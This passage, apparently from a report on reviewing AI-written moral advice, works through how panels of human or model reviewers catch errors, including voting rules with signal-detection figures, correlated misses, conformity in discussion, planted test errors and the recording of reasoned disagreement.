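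In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, either answering at the same time or taking turns, and the format affected their judgements. But the models assigned the blame, so the study doesn't show whether debate helps a human reviewer. Testing that would require moral cases with settled answers and human judges who see either a debate or a single answer.

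### Combining several reviewers

Several reviewers can catch errors that one would miss, but they also raise more false alarms. In one version of the used-car experiment, people rejected about 44% of wrong advice and 32% of correct advice. If three reviewers of moral advice had the same rates and judged independently, all three would miss an error about 18% of the time (0.56³), so at least one would catch it 82% of the time. All three would accept a sound answer about 31% of the time (0.68³), so at least one would wrongly flag it 69% of the time.

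| Rule for flagging an answer | Errors caught | Sound answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 44% | 32% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Any of three reviewers | 82% | 69% | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| At least two of three | 41% | 24% | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| All three | 9% | 3% | 0.47 | 1.61 |
| At least four of nine | 62% | 32% | 0.77 | 0.09 |

If one answer in ten is flawed, the "any of three" rule flags about 70 of every 100 answers, and only eight of those contain an error. That many false alarms may be acceptable for advice to patients with a fever, but would waste reviewers' time on advice about birthday parties.

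A majority vote reduces false alarms, but here it also catches slightly fewer errors than one reviewer does. Each reviewer misses more than half of the errors, so most panels will too. If nine reviewers instead flag an answer whenever at least four of them object, they raise no more false alarms than a single reviewer and catch 62% of the errors instead of 44%.

These figures assume that reviewers' mistakes are independent, which is rarely true. Suppose half the errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 80% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer catches 8%. Each reviewer still catches 44% overall, but three reviewers together catch only 61%, because they find nearly all the obvious errors and tend to miss the same subtle ones.

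Discussion can make reviewers' judgements even more alike. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, groups discussed the question after reading a debate, and their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Combining people's separate answers in a vote weighted by confidence worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

Conformity can suppress a correct view in panels of models. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a question, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority gave in 54% of the time. Without that requirement, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it more often (25.8%) than minority judges with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). Increasing the panel from three to seven judges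 did not significantly improve final accuracy. But in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

These were factual questions, but the results suggest that reviewers assessing answers to moral questions should record their verdicts before they talk to each other, and that a panel should include people with different training.

### Planted test errors

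An organisation can measure its reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates by mixing test answers into their normal work. Some should contain planted errors, and others should be sound but surprising. The test needs to be fairly large. If a reviewer catches nine of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for their true hit rate runs from about 26% to 66%.

Planted errors also show whether reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each catch 44% of errors and their misses are independent, both should miss about 31%. In the example with obvious and subtle errors, both would miss 44%. An organisation that finds more shared misses than independence predicts would gain more from adding a different kind of reviewer than from adding another similar one.

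A test with planted errors will overstate how well reviewers perform if those errors are easier to find than real ones. Contradictions and invented laws are easy to plant, but leaving out a relevant duty takes more thought. Errors that reviewers missed and someone discovered later can make the test more realistic.

### Disagreement that is not error

Two reviewers may disagree because one missed something or because they weigh the same considerations differently. A "pass" or "fail" doesn't show which happened. For each objection, reviewers should record the standard they applied, the sentence or omission they object to, and whether they consider it a breach of the standard or something reasonable people could disagree about.

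After reaching their own verdicts, reviewers can read each other's reasons. Suppose an AI advises Alex to keep climbing a mountain to collect data, and one reviewer passes the advice while the other fails it. If the first says, "I hadn't noticed that a rescue was impossible," that reviewer missed an error. But suppose Alex only has sore feet and both reviewers understand the risks, but one thinks the data is worth the discomfort and the other doesn't. Neither has made a mistake by a stated standard, and the record should contain both views with their reasons instead of an average. It should also keep each reviewer's original verdict, since someone who changes their mind after a discussion may have found a better reason or may have given in.
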